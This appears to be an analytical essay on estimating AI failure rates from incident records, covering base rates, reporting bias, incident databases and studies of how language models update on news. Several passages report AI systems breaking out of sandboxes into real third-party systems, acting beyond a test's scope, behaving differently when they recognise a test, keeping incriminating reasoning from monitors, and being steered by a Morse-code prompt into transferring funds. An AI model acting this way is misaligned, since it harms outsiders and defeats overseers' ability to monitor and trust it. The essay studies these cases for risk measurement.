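A judge that reads about the failure but not the 99 clean runs will be 98% sure of the high rate when it should be 26% sure. If there were one failure in 1,000 runs, neither rate would fit well, and a more realistic judge would allow for rates in between and settle near 0.1%. Whether a judge has overreacted also depends on what it believed beforehand. A judge that gave the high rate only a 0.1% chance would reach 33% after a failure in the first run.

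It is rarely obvious how many runs a real incident should be counted against. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of one in 47,000. After a fourth turned up, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. This search found the same four cases and no others as severe, a rate of one in 2.3 million flagged transcripts, or one in 120 million overall.

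These rates differ by a factor of more than 2,000, and none is clearly the right one. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack anybody. All four incidents happened in tests built by a single outside partner, so the most informative rate might be one based on the much smaller number of runs in that partner's misconfigured environments. The incidents show that a model in a supposedly closed test can harm outsiders, but they are much weaker evidence of how often Claude does such things in ordinary use.

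The total number of runs is clearer for an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of a hacking test, affecting real people and organisations, in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21%, with a plausible range of roughly 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access for these runs, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. A judge should take the figure seriously for runs under the same conditions, but applying it to customers who use a Claude model to edit spreadsheets would be a serious mistake.

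### How fast AI risk drifts

Flood risk in a town changes slowly, so Gallagher could fairly compare homeowners with someone who used fifty years of records. The risk from AI can change faster because developers replace their models every few months. Incident counts are a poor measure of that change because they also rise when people report more. Comparing two models on the same test is a better measure.

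Anthropic has compared two model releases in sandboxes, the closed environments that limit which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. In deliberately weakened sandboxes, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, released five months later, did so in 3.1%, according to figures reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

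Heavy discounting does well here. Suppose a judge in November has only these two measurements and wants to estimate the current model's rate. Weighting them equally gives 21%, about seven times too high. A monthly discount factor of 0.9 gives 16%. A factor of 0.5, which made the judge erratic in the 24-month example, gives 4.2%.

But scores changed a lot between some models and hardly at all between others, which doesn't look like a random walk with equal steps. Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model, scored 3.3%, almost the same as Mythos 5.2. A judge that knows which model produced each observation can do better than any monthly discount by giving little weight to data from replaced models and roughly equal weight to all the data from the current one. This is still approximate, because developers also change the safeguards and tools around a model. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber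 capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that AISI also saw cyber abilities improve within a version.

The size of the change also depends on what the test counts. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in a weakened sandbox, with something useful just outside. Recent Claude models still reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they then misbehaved much less often than earlier models. Counting every reach outside would therefore show a much larger remaining problem than counting only the misbehavior that followed.

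Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's audit found signs that this recognition shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. Anthropic gave little indication of how much it changed the model's behaviour. Those transcripts come from a different test, so they can't show how much of the twelvefold fall would carry over to real use, though at least some of it probably would.

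Hacking ability has moved just as abruptly in the opposite direction. AISI's hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, took five months to design and build, and its makers planted no way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it, while GPT-6 Astra broke in on every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of completed runs as eleven. A model with a true success rate of 76% would succeed eleven times in a row about one time in twenty, so GPT-6 Astra's true rate is probably higher. GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in all twelve of its runs, at a median cost of $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

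The conditions favoured the models. Their cyber safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI intended. But these conditions do not explain why one model always failed and the next always succeeded. In this case, the experts expected too little change. AISI's chief executive said the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

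Other tests of the same two OpenAI models show a much smaller difference. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that average success in simulated network attacks was 94% for Sol and 100% for Astra. The figures were 85% and 100% for finding and exploiting software flaws, and 51% and 52% for evading detection. The first two tests left little room for improvement. A modest gain in skill can also greatly increase the success rate of long attacks. If an attack takes 20 steps and the attacker completes each with a probability of 85%, the whole attack succeeds 4% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. A judge that tracked only complete attacks would see a sudden jump in risk that it could have predicted from success rates on single steps.

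The same change of model reduced some other risks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. But Astra was also better at keeping incriminating information out of its written reasoning, which makes misbehaviour harder to catch. A judge that knows only that a new model has arrived should become less certain about most of these risks, without assuming that they have all risen or all fallen.

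Discounting is the wrong method when there is a clear trend. ARY News reports AISI's estimate that performance on cyber tasks has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. An estimate from November 2025 had put the doubling time at 8 months. With growth this fast, a judge's estimate would stay at about 45% of the current value with a discount factor of 0.9. A factor of 0.5 would raise that to 88% but make the estimate much more sensitive to noise. Extending the trend avoids the lag, as long as the trend continues. However, this is a trend in ability, and the rate of incidents also depends on safeguards and on how many people try to cause harm.

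Reliance on recent data is therefore weak evidence that a judge overweights recent incidents. For a risk that changed twelvefold in five months, it is a mistake to weight two years of records equally. A better criticism of a judge that heavily discounts older records is that it responds the same way to a new model and to a bad month with an old one.

### Caution after an incident

Some people would defend a strong reaction even if the evidence did not justify it. A needless pause delays a developer's work by some weeks, but a second serious incident could be catastrophic, so it seems reasonable to err on the side of caution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company did something like this in the summer of 2026, when it paused evaluations after the break-ins and added safeguards. A pause also gives the developer time to find out what went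 wrong, which may justify the delay even when a repeat is unlikely.

The argument is sound about the decision to pause, but it doesn't bear on the probability of a failure. Suppose a pause costs $1 million and would prevent a failure that costs $200 million. Pausing is worthwhile when the probability of the failure exceeds 1/200, or 0.5%. This threshold is low because the failure costs so much more than the pause. If the judge's actual estimate after an incident is 0.2%, the expected loss is $400,000, which is less than the cost of the pause, so pausing isn't worthwhile. A judge that reports 1% "to be safe" makes the pause look worthwhile, but it counts the size of the loss twice, because the 0.5% threshold already accounts for it.

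A board may still want to pause at 0.2% because it expects a larger loss or tolerates less risk. It can do so without asking the judge to change the probability.

Failures can become less likely while the damage they could do grows. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk from its agents into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. The company says the likelihood has steadily fallen, while the possible damage grows with the models' abilities and access. If the likelihood fell to a tenth of its earlier level and the possible damage grew twentyfold, the expected loss would double. A developer would then be right to tighten its safeguards even as its judges reported fewer failures.

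Lopsided losses are also a poor reason to single out the latest incident, because they apply just as much to a severe failure that has not happened yet. A judge that adds a safety margin only to risks in the news changes how risks rank, and a less publicized risk with a higher expected loss may go untested. The precautionary argument supports a margin for every risk with severe consequences, whether or not it has been in the news.

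Extra caution can also reduce safety. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its users for permission at each turn, and they approved about 93% of the requests. Anthropic found that the more requests people saw, the less attention they paid to each one. An alarm that goes off too often after an incident could have the same effect on the staff who answer it.

Developers can be open about choosing caution. When Anthropic launched its model Fable 5, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that the company had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Pogorelec reports that by November, Fable 5.2 was blocking about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, though Anthropic considered its safeguards equally robust. The number of blocked requests alone does not show whether Anthropic's estimate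 of the danger had changed.

The same ambiguity can affect a judge's estimates. If a judge assumes that the rate was constant over the 24-month record, its best estimate is 0.375 incidents a month, but nine incidents are too few to make that estimate precise. If underestimating the rate is nine times as bad as overestimating it by the same amount, the best single number to report is the one the judge gives a 90% chance of being high enough (the 90th percentile of its distribution for the rate). With the usual distribution for an unknown rate (a gamma distribution with a mean of 0.375, based on 24 months), that number is 0.54 incidents a month.

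This is the same figure that the judge with a discount factor of 0.9 gave as its best estimate, but that judge gives recent months more weight, while this one is being careful. After a year without incidents, the careful judge would report 0.36 and the discounting judge 0.14. An outsider could tell them apart sooner by asking each judge for both its best estimate and its 90th percentile.

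## What incident records can say about frequency

The judges in the 24-month example saw every incident and knew that use was the same each month. A developer can get nearly the same information from its own logs. Anyone who estimates how often AI fails in the wider world has to rely on public collections of incidents, which contain only what journalists, companies and editors chose to record. Those choices determine whether the first premise, that judges see an unfair sample of incidents, is true.

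### How the main records are built

The AI Incident Database (AIID) belongs to the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Editors and members of the public submit news articles, court filings and other public documents, and the editors merge all reports of one event into a single numbered incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system that played a causal role, harm or a credible near miss, and adequate evidence. A near miss counts only if something other than the system's own safeguards prevented the harm. For example, a robot moving dangerously qualifies if a worker cuts its power, but usually not if it detects the fault and shuts itself down. The database therefore leaves out much of the evidence that safeguards work.

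Reported AI incidents grew by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026), and intake at the AI Incident Database has since accelerated. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) lists 101 new entries for August to October 2025, or 34 a month. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists 148 for May to July 2026, or 49 a month. The numbering then rose by 210 in about three and a half months, or 60 a month, and the newest entry on the database's front page in mid-November 2026 was number 1828.

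Some of these entries reflect what the editors were looking for. Atherton noticed reports of manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo and worked backwards through the local coverage, so at least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. The same batch includes an arrest in Maryland in June 2021 that allegedly relied on facial recognition. A judge that sorted incidents by the date they entered the database would treat this five-year-old arrest as recent and might rank Kosovo among the most dangerous places in the world for AI. Atherton warns readers not to take such clusters as measures of frequency. Under the editors' guide, researchers should not present counts as safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure. The guide also lists availability bias among the errors that editors make.

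The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a largely automatic record of AI incidents. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (AI led to harm), hazards (AI could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. The page puts the number of incidents and hazards found each day at around 10 in one place and 30 in another. In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,565 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AIID.

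A public statement alone can count as a hazard. Of the nine entries dated 2 December 2026, five recorded warnings, including Elon Musk's about human extinction and the Swiss financial regulator's about cyberattacks. A judge that counted these as incidents would raise its estimate because other people were worried, as happens in an availability cascade. The monitor labels hazards separately, so a careful user can exclude them.

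Long-running stories are harder to correct for because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD says that later articles are likely to become separate events. Another entry dated 2 December concerns a settlement over pirated books that Anthropic had agreed to in 2025. An event with more coverage has more chances to enter the record twice. The OECD also changed its sorting method in November 2024 and is still relabelling older entries, so a comparison across that date may mix two methods. The OECD calls the monitor a tracker of "media discourse" and says that the entries are probably only a subset of all incidents. It also says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, although they seem to be getting more attention.

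According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its reports from the AIID, covering 1,600 incidents so far, and uses a language model to label each incident by cause, type of risk and severity. Because the tracker collects no incidents of its own, a judge that finds the same rise in both records has only one piece of evidence for it. In the Initiative's timeline, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell. The Initiative warns of sampling bias and calls such trends indicative.

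The labels are uncertain too. In a pilot with ten incidents, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) found that two expert reviewers agreed only modestly on severity, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With revised instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the experts' joint verdict at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but the researchers had used the same ten incidents to revise the instructions. When models assigned incidents to the risk levels of the EU's AI law, 43% of their errors were too high and 57% were too low. This is direct but slight evidence about how AI models rate AI risk, and it shows no general tendency to exaggerate.

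### What the news selects

News organisations differ in the AI harms they cover. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to extract the harms described in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 45% of the South African articles and 25% of the Israeli ones. Within the United States, 43% of articles from right-leaning outlets covered malicious use of AI, compared with 36% from left-leaning ones. A judge would therefore rank the risks differently depending on which outlets it read. The study didn't measure how often each harm occurs, so it can't show which outlets' coverage best matched the actual frequencies. It also covers only articles that the researchers could download freely.

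Harms that build up slowly rarely make the news. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) pooled three public records, including those of the AIID and the OECD, to collect 1,331 incidents involving children. It warns that subtle persuasion or growing dependence on a chatbot seldom produces a reportable event. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, found that news and social media mostly discussed language models in health through isolated episodes and often reduced their risks to wrong information.

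Whether an incident is recorded can also depend on the size and openness of the organisations involved. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that databases built on news overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. Incident 1828 is on record because Epoch AI, a research organisation, published its own account of AI agents that had tried to exploit its website during another firm's safety test.

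The databases also influence the news. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an informal AIID blog post in which an editor wrote that deepfake fraud had become a standard business model. Four days later, the *Guardian* ran a headline attributing a similar finding to a "study". An AI judge that read both would probably count the editor's assessment twice.

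The records do not necessarily favour the newest incidents. Growing public attention to AI inflates recent counts, and Atherton told Booth that closer media scrutiny partly explains the rise in incidents. However, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that individual failures will become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine, and its best guess is that this growing under-reporting outweighs the effect of attention.

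Recording delays also make incidents in the latest months look less frequent than they were. Abraham and colleagues found that incidents with self-driving cars were added to the AIID an average of 170 days late. They also judged that bursts of coverage after a fatal crash were short and did not systematically bias the record for these cars. The public records are clearly an unrepresentative sample of AI failures, but the evidence that they overstate recent failures is mixed.

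### Why a count is not a rate

An incident count mixes three quantities, which Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, try to separate:

entries = exposure × events per unit of exposure × share of events reported.

If a chatbot fails in a particular way 100 times a month, in 10 million conversations, and 5% of those failures reach a public database, the database gains 5 entries a month. Then one case becomes a scandal. Journalists look for more cases, victims recognise what happened to them, and the share reported rises to 15%. The database now gains 15 entries a month, although the chatbot's failure rate hasn't changed.

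| Situation | Conversations (millions) | Failures per million | Failures | Share reported | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scandal | 10 | 10 | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| After, if only reporting changed | 10 | 10 | 100 | 15% | 15 |
| After, if only use changed | 30 | 10 | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| After, if only the failure rate changed | 10 | 30 | 300 | 5% | 15 |

The last three rows produce the same record but call for different responses, because only the final row describes a chatbot that has become more dangerous per conversation.

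A significance test would not help. If the average were still 5 entries a month, chance would produce 15 or more only about once in 4,400 months, so the judge would correctly conclude that something had changed. But the change was in the reporting, and discounting old data more heavily would only make the judge reach the wrong answer sooner.

Changes in reporting can also make a useless safeguard look effective. Suppose the developer adds one at the height of the scandal. When attention fades and the share of incidents reported returns to 5%, entries fall by two-thirds.

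A judge that knows roughly how reporting varies can at least set limits on how much the number of failures changed. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends estimating how much unreported incidents could change a result. If the share reported could be anywhere from 5% to 15% in either month, the 5 entries represent 33 to 100 failures and the 15 entries represent 100 to 300. The record is therefore consistent with anything from no change to a ninefold increase.

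Comparing incident counts over time is safer when the share of failures reported stays constant. A rise from 5 entries to 10 then means that failures doubled, whether that share is 5% or 50%. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to totals for this reason. But a scandal changes the share reported, so trends are least reliable just after one.

In their own case study, the researchers asked how often AI systems encourage, or fail to discourage, self-harm when people in the United States seek support for it. The AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. When the researchers instead counted the harms described within those entries, the total rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Three of the 2025 entries, including one that draws on a statement by OpenAI about its users, each cover many cases and probably account for nearly all of the increase. When a company publishes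 a figure for the first time, the recorded total can grow enormously even if the amount of harm hasn't changed.

### The same problem in medicine and aviation

Medical regulators know that publicity affects reports of suspected side effects. In 2007, the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid drug, changed the inactive ingredients in the tablets it sold in New Zealand. The national monitoring centre had received 14 reports of side effects in the previous thirty years, but received more than 1,400 in the eighteen months after the change (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, *BMJ*, 2009). The active ingredient was the same, and tests found the old and new tablets equivalent. Some of the same researchers later found that reports of symptoms mentioned in television coverage rose after the broadcasts.

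Some of those patients may really have felt worse because they expected to. Publicity can also increase real AI incidents, for example by teaching more people how to misuse a tool, so a judge should not dismiss every rise after a scandal as a change in reporting. Publicity does not always have a large effect, either. Hoffman and colleagues, who studied safety alerts from the US Food and Drug Administration in 2014, found little sign that alerts generally led to more reports.

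In American aviation, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report safety problems confidentially to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA warns that the number of reports about a problem does not show how common it is, because reporting is voluntary and the reports are not a random sample. It treats the counts as a lower limit on how often the problem occurs.

*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) summarises evidence that this caution is justified. Gao and colleagues found that accidents in US commercial aviation help predict later voluntary reports, even after allowing for the earlier pattern of reporting. Interviews with pilots working in Greece suggest that fear of blame and career damage keeps some from reporting. Van der Meer and colleagues found that news attention per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017, while such accidents became rarer. A judge that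 estimated the danger of flying from coverage per crash would have wrongly concluded that the danger was increasing.

Aviation can measure its progress on safety because it counts flights and passengers separately from accidents. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. No comparable public figure exists for most uses of AI.

### What reporting laws will add

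California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers of the largest AI models to report certain incidents to the state. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the laws cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control at only a handful of companies. Most entries in the AIID, such as deepfake scams and invented legal citations, fall well outside that scope. Neither law requires the reports to be public, but California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised, aggregated annual summary from 2027.

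The EU AI Act goes further, requiring companies that provide or use "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report them to the EU's AI Office. But Mengesha and colleagues note that no institution is required to combine or publish these reports, and that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

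These laws will add little information about exposure. A report under California's SB 53 must give the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. It need not include the number of runs or conversations without an incident. New York requires much the same details. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models focuses on causes. Under the draft quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), providers would report the chain of events that led to an incident and an analysis of its root cause. The EU also requires some providers to monitor their systems after release, which may produce usage data, but it prescribes no method for analysing the data.

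The reporting duties will still give journalists less influence over which severe incidents regulators hear about. They will also create breaks in the record when they take effect. If New York receives its first reports in early 2027, a judge with access to them should not mistake the start of a reporting duty for a rise in danger.

California's reporting rules for self-driving cars are a better model. Companies that test these cars on the state's public roads must report collisions, and the state also keeps records of the miles the cars drive without human control. Abraham and colleagues used these records to compare 75 incidents in the AIID with official collisions and mileage. They concluded that statistical corrections to media reports were not enough to determine the state of a risk, and that experts who know the technology should make the final assessment. A similar rule for AI agents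 would require developers to report the number of runs along with the incidents.

### Estimating what the records miss

When nobody publishes exposure data, researchers use substitutes, some of them crude. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues counted the stars on eight popular software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and halved each star's weight every two years. People star a project more to bookmark it than to record that they used it. Mengesha and colleagues advise giving no estimate when the plausible values differ by more than a factor of 100.

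Developers could estimate frequency much better with their own data. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* recommends getting audit data from the organisations that run AI systems, including logs of failures caught before they did harm. Such logs would include the cases where safeguards worked, which the AIID leaves out.

A random sample of conversations avoids the reporting problem because a scandal does not affect which conversations the sample includes. In the example with 100 failures in 10 million conversations, a random sample of 300,000 would contain about three failures in any month when the failure rate and amount of use stayed the same. That is enough to establish the rate's order of magnitude, but not to detect a small change.

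No human team could read so many conversations each month, but AI could. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's search for break-ins. The reviewer's own errors then become important. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, it would produce about 300 false alarms for three real failures. People would need to check the flagged cases before anyone calculated a rate, as well as some of the unflagged ones to see what the reviewer had missed. (Tests that measure a failure rate directly face similar problems.)

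A third method estimates the unseen total from the overlap between two lists. Ecologists use it to count animals, and epidemiologists to count cases of disease. Suppose one database records 60 incidents of some kind, another records 40, and 12 appear in both. The first database caught 12 of the second one's 40 incidents, or 30%. If it also caught 30% of all incidents, then its 60 entries imply a total of

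60 × 40 / 12 = 200.

The two lists together contain 88 different incidents, so if the estimated total of about 200 is right, about 112 are missing from both. With only 12 matches, chance alone makes the estimate imprecise, and the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 130 to 290.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident in one list is no more likely than any other incident to be in the second. Databases that draw on the same news are not independent. Suppose there are 200 incidents, 50 notorious and 150 obscure. The first database records 40 notorious incidents and 20 obscure ones, and the second records 30 and 10. They will then have about 25 incidents in common, instead of the 12 expected if they were independent, and the formula will give a total of about 95, less than half the true number.

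Shared sources make the estimated total too low. In the extreme case, comparing the MIT tracker with the AIID would suggest that hardly any incidents were missing, because one is a copy of the other. The estimate is too high if two databases specialise in different countries or languages, because they then overlap less than independent lists would. Missing that two entries describe the same event also makes it too high. An estimate for AI incidents would be most credible if the lists came from different kinds of source, such as news reports and insurance claims.

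### What the databases are good for

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives the aim of these databases as making similar incidents less likely, so the people who maintain them could fairly say they never set out to measure frequency. A single well-documented case can be enough to help prevent a repeat. In May 2026, someone reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot, transfer $200,000 in tokens. A developer of a similar bot can test for this weakness without knowing how many other bots have been affected.

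Unrepresentative cases can also support useful comparisons. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) accepts that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics, but compares incidents that led to a response with similar ones that did not, to find out what made the difference. Deliberate searches like the one in Kosovo make the counts harder to interpret, but they preserve cases that the international press overlooked.

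This defence covers an AI auditor that looks up past failures to suggest what could go wrong with a new product, but not one that treats the number of matching incidents as a measure of likelihood, or a team that divides its testing time according to how many entries each kind of failure has.

The records are also of limited use for learning what causes incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that public databases mostly contain high-level information, which is enough to sort incidents into types. To find out why an agent misbehaved, an investigator usually needs its logs, which normally stay with the company that ran it.

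## Whether language models overweight recent evidence

The second premise is that judges give too much weight to the latest evidence. If so, even a complete incident record, with every run counted, could mislead them. A language model could make this error for several reasons. It may have learned the wrong frequencies in training, which leaves it little to set against a fresh report. The search tool that prepares its briefing may favour new material. Or the model may receive both old and new evidence and give the new evidence too much weight. Researchers have tested all of these possibilities, but with coins, news events, web searches and management decisions rather than AI incidents.

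### What models know about frequencies

A judge with an accurate estimate of how rare a failure is has good reason to change that estimate only slightly after one more case. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested how accurately models estimate how common ordinary things are in the United States. Their questions came from ten large datasets on subjects such as health, income, education and crime. One question was how likely it is that a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana. A model scored 0 if it did no better than an uninformed guess, and 100 if its answers were statistically indistinguishable from the real figures.

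When asked for probabilities directly, the best open-weight models (which anyone can download) averaged 41 on questions that gave one characteristic of a person, such as age, and 33 on questions that gave two to five. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than these on a subset of the harder questions. But giving the overall average for each question, whatever the person's characteristics, would have scored 46 on that subset. Plečko and colleagues note that if this baseline were set as the zero point, every model they tested would score close to zero. When they let GPT-4.1 search the web on 11 tasks where it had scored 0, it scored 0 on all of them again.

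An AI risk judge needs figures such as how often a coding agent with access to a company's live database deletes data it should have kept. Public text contains far fewer reliable figures on such deletions than on diabetes, so models have probably learned the deletion rate less well.

Ignorance of a rate doesn't necessarily make a model overweight recent evidence. A model can have such high confidence in a wrong estimate that it hardly reacts to new cases. And a judge that is very uncertain about a rate should react strongly to the first good evidence, as in the earlier example of the new agent that failed in its first run. The benchmark tests models' knowledge of rates, so it can't show how they respond to new evidence.

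*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* tests 20 models from 2024 or earlier for 30 human-like biases. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the strongest possible bias in the usual human direction. The availability test, which adds a recent example to a question about probability, produced an average score of 0.11, slightly below the average of 0.13 for all 30 biases. In the usual form of the measure, 0.11 corresponds to an estimate of 56% with the example and 50% without it. Scores for individual models ranged from −0.10 to 0.26. Part of the small average effect may be justified.

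Survivorship bias, the error of judging from the cases that passed through some filter and forgetting the rest, had a much higher average score of 0.41. The clinician who remembered only the patients who had attempted suicide made a similar mistake. The tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but they suggest that forgetting the uneventful runs missing from its briefing could distort a judge's assessment more than the vividness of the incidents in it.

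The same battery tests for *conservatism*, the tendency to revise a belief too little when new evidence arrives. The average score was close to zero, at 0.03, because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Individual models' scores ranged from −0.44 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.60 for Phi-3.5. The average is therefore almost no help in determining whether a particular judge overreacts.

The test batteries barely cover base rates. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reused the 30-bias dataset for the judgment questions in *CogBias*. They list base rates among the subjects it covers, but the dataset's own list of biases includes no test of whether a model ignores base rates. They also state that their benchmark leaves out availability, though they found that a mix of other triggers, such as irrelevant starting numbers and money already spent, shifted the judgments of three models by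 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points on average.

### Adding news to the question

Most AI forecasters search for recent articles before they answer, so how news changes a model's forecast matters more in practice than what the model learned in training. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* compares four models' forecasts with and without news on 150 yes-or-no questions, 25 in each of six categories. The questions came from prediction websites and concerned events that happened after the models' training data ended. For the forecasts with news, each model received up to ten news snippets from before the question's date.

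| Model | Finance, without and with news | Technology, without and with news | All 150 questions, without and with news |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56%, 60% | 68%, 68% | 94 correct, 99 correct |
| GPT-4.1 | 40%, 68% | 72%, 64% | 99 correct, 94 correct |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44%, 56% | 68%, 52% | 95 correct, 92 correct |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48%, 52% | 64%, 48% | 94 correct, 88 correct |

News helped all four models on finance questions and hurt three of them on technology questions. Across all questions, it helped only GPT-5. These differences are small. One question is worth four percentage points within a category, and a net change of five answers in 150 could easily be chance, so the results don't support a general claim that news makes forecasts worse.

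The evidence for recency bias in this experiment comes from the models' written reasoning. One model correctly predicted that the S&P 500, an index of American shares, would not be above 6,050 on 13 June, but switched to the wrong answer after reading about record highs and analysts' raised targets. Some change was reasonable, since an index near a record is more likely to pass the next round number than one far below it. One question's outcome cannot show how much change would have been right, and the researchers did not measure how much weight the models gave to old and new information.

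Some of the mistakes models made after reading news did not come from overweighting recent evidence. Without news, one model correctly predicted that applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. After reading news, it took MATS to mean the Mid-America Trucking Show and predicted that they would not. In another case, a model treated a possible tariff in the headlines as already decided by the government. A study that counted every worse forecast as recency bias would have misclassified both errors.

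A larger experiment shows more clearly that news can worsen a small model's forecasts. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) used 500 resolved questions and a collection of 17.4 million news articles. It mainly studied fake news planted to mislead forecasters, but it also tested them with genuine articles alone. In that test, the Brier score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, worsened from 0.159 without news to 0.250 with it. Only 15% of the events happened, so a forecaster that always answered 15% would have scored 0.127, better than the model in either condition. Prediction-market prices scored 0.074.

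Most of the damage came from one simple error. A Brier score can be split into the squared gap between the average forecast and the actual frequency, plus the variance of the individual errors. The model's average forecast was 33% without news and 49% with it. The first part of the score therefore rose from

(0.33 − 0.15)² = 0.03 to (0.49 − 0.15)² = 0.12,

which accounts for about nine-tenths of the total increase. News made the model think that nearly everything was more likely. It did not make the model worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The chance that it gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't rose slightly, from 71% to 72%.

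But this error may have little to do with recency. All the articles were from the 60 days before the forecast, so there were no older ones to compare them with. Journalists seldom write about something that nobody expects to happen, so a model that treats any article about an event as evidence that it will happen will overestimate its probability, whatever the article's date. A briefing made up of incident reports has the same slant.

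Lu and Zhang improved the score from 0.250 to 0.222 by having the model make one forecast per article, plus one without any article, and taking the median. A version that told the model to respect base rates and gave it fewer, more relevant articles scored 0.184. Both methods still produced worse forecasts than the model made without news.

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, reached the opposite conclusion about models of similar size (1.5 to 8 billion parameters). They collected 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item from Metaculus, a website where people publish probabilities for future events. They compared how far a model's confidence moved after the news with how far the human forecasters' combined estimate had moved. The models' confidence often moved in the right direction but not far enough.

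This result also depends on the standard of comparison. The human estimate reflects everything the forecasters learned between the question's opening and the date of the news, while the model received only one headline and a short extract, so even a model that used that item perfectly would usually have moved less than the crowd. The 1-to-10 scale on which the models stated their confidence is also too coarse to show small changes. Yuan and colleagues also measured confidence from the probabilities of the words the models produced, but this measure was no better. So small models may overreact or underreact to news, depending on whether researchers judge them by outcomes or by other forecasters, and on how much text the models receive.

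### A preference for newer dates

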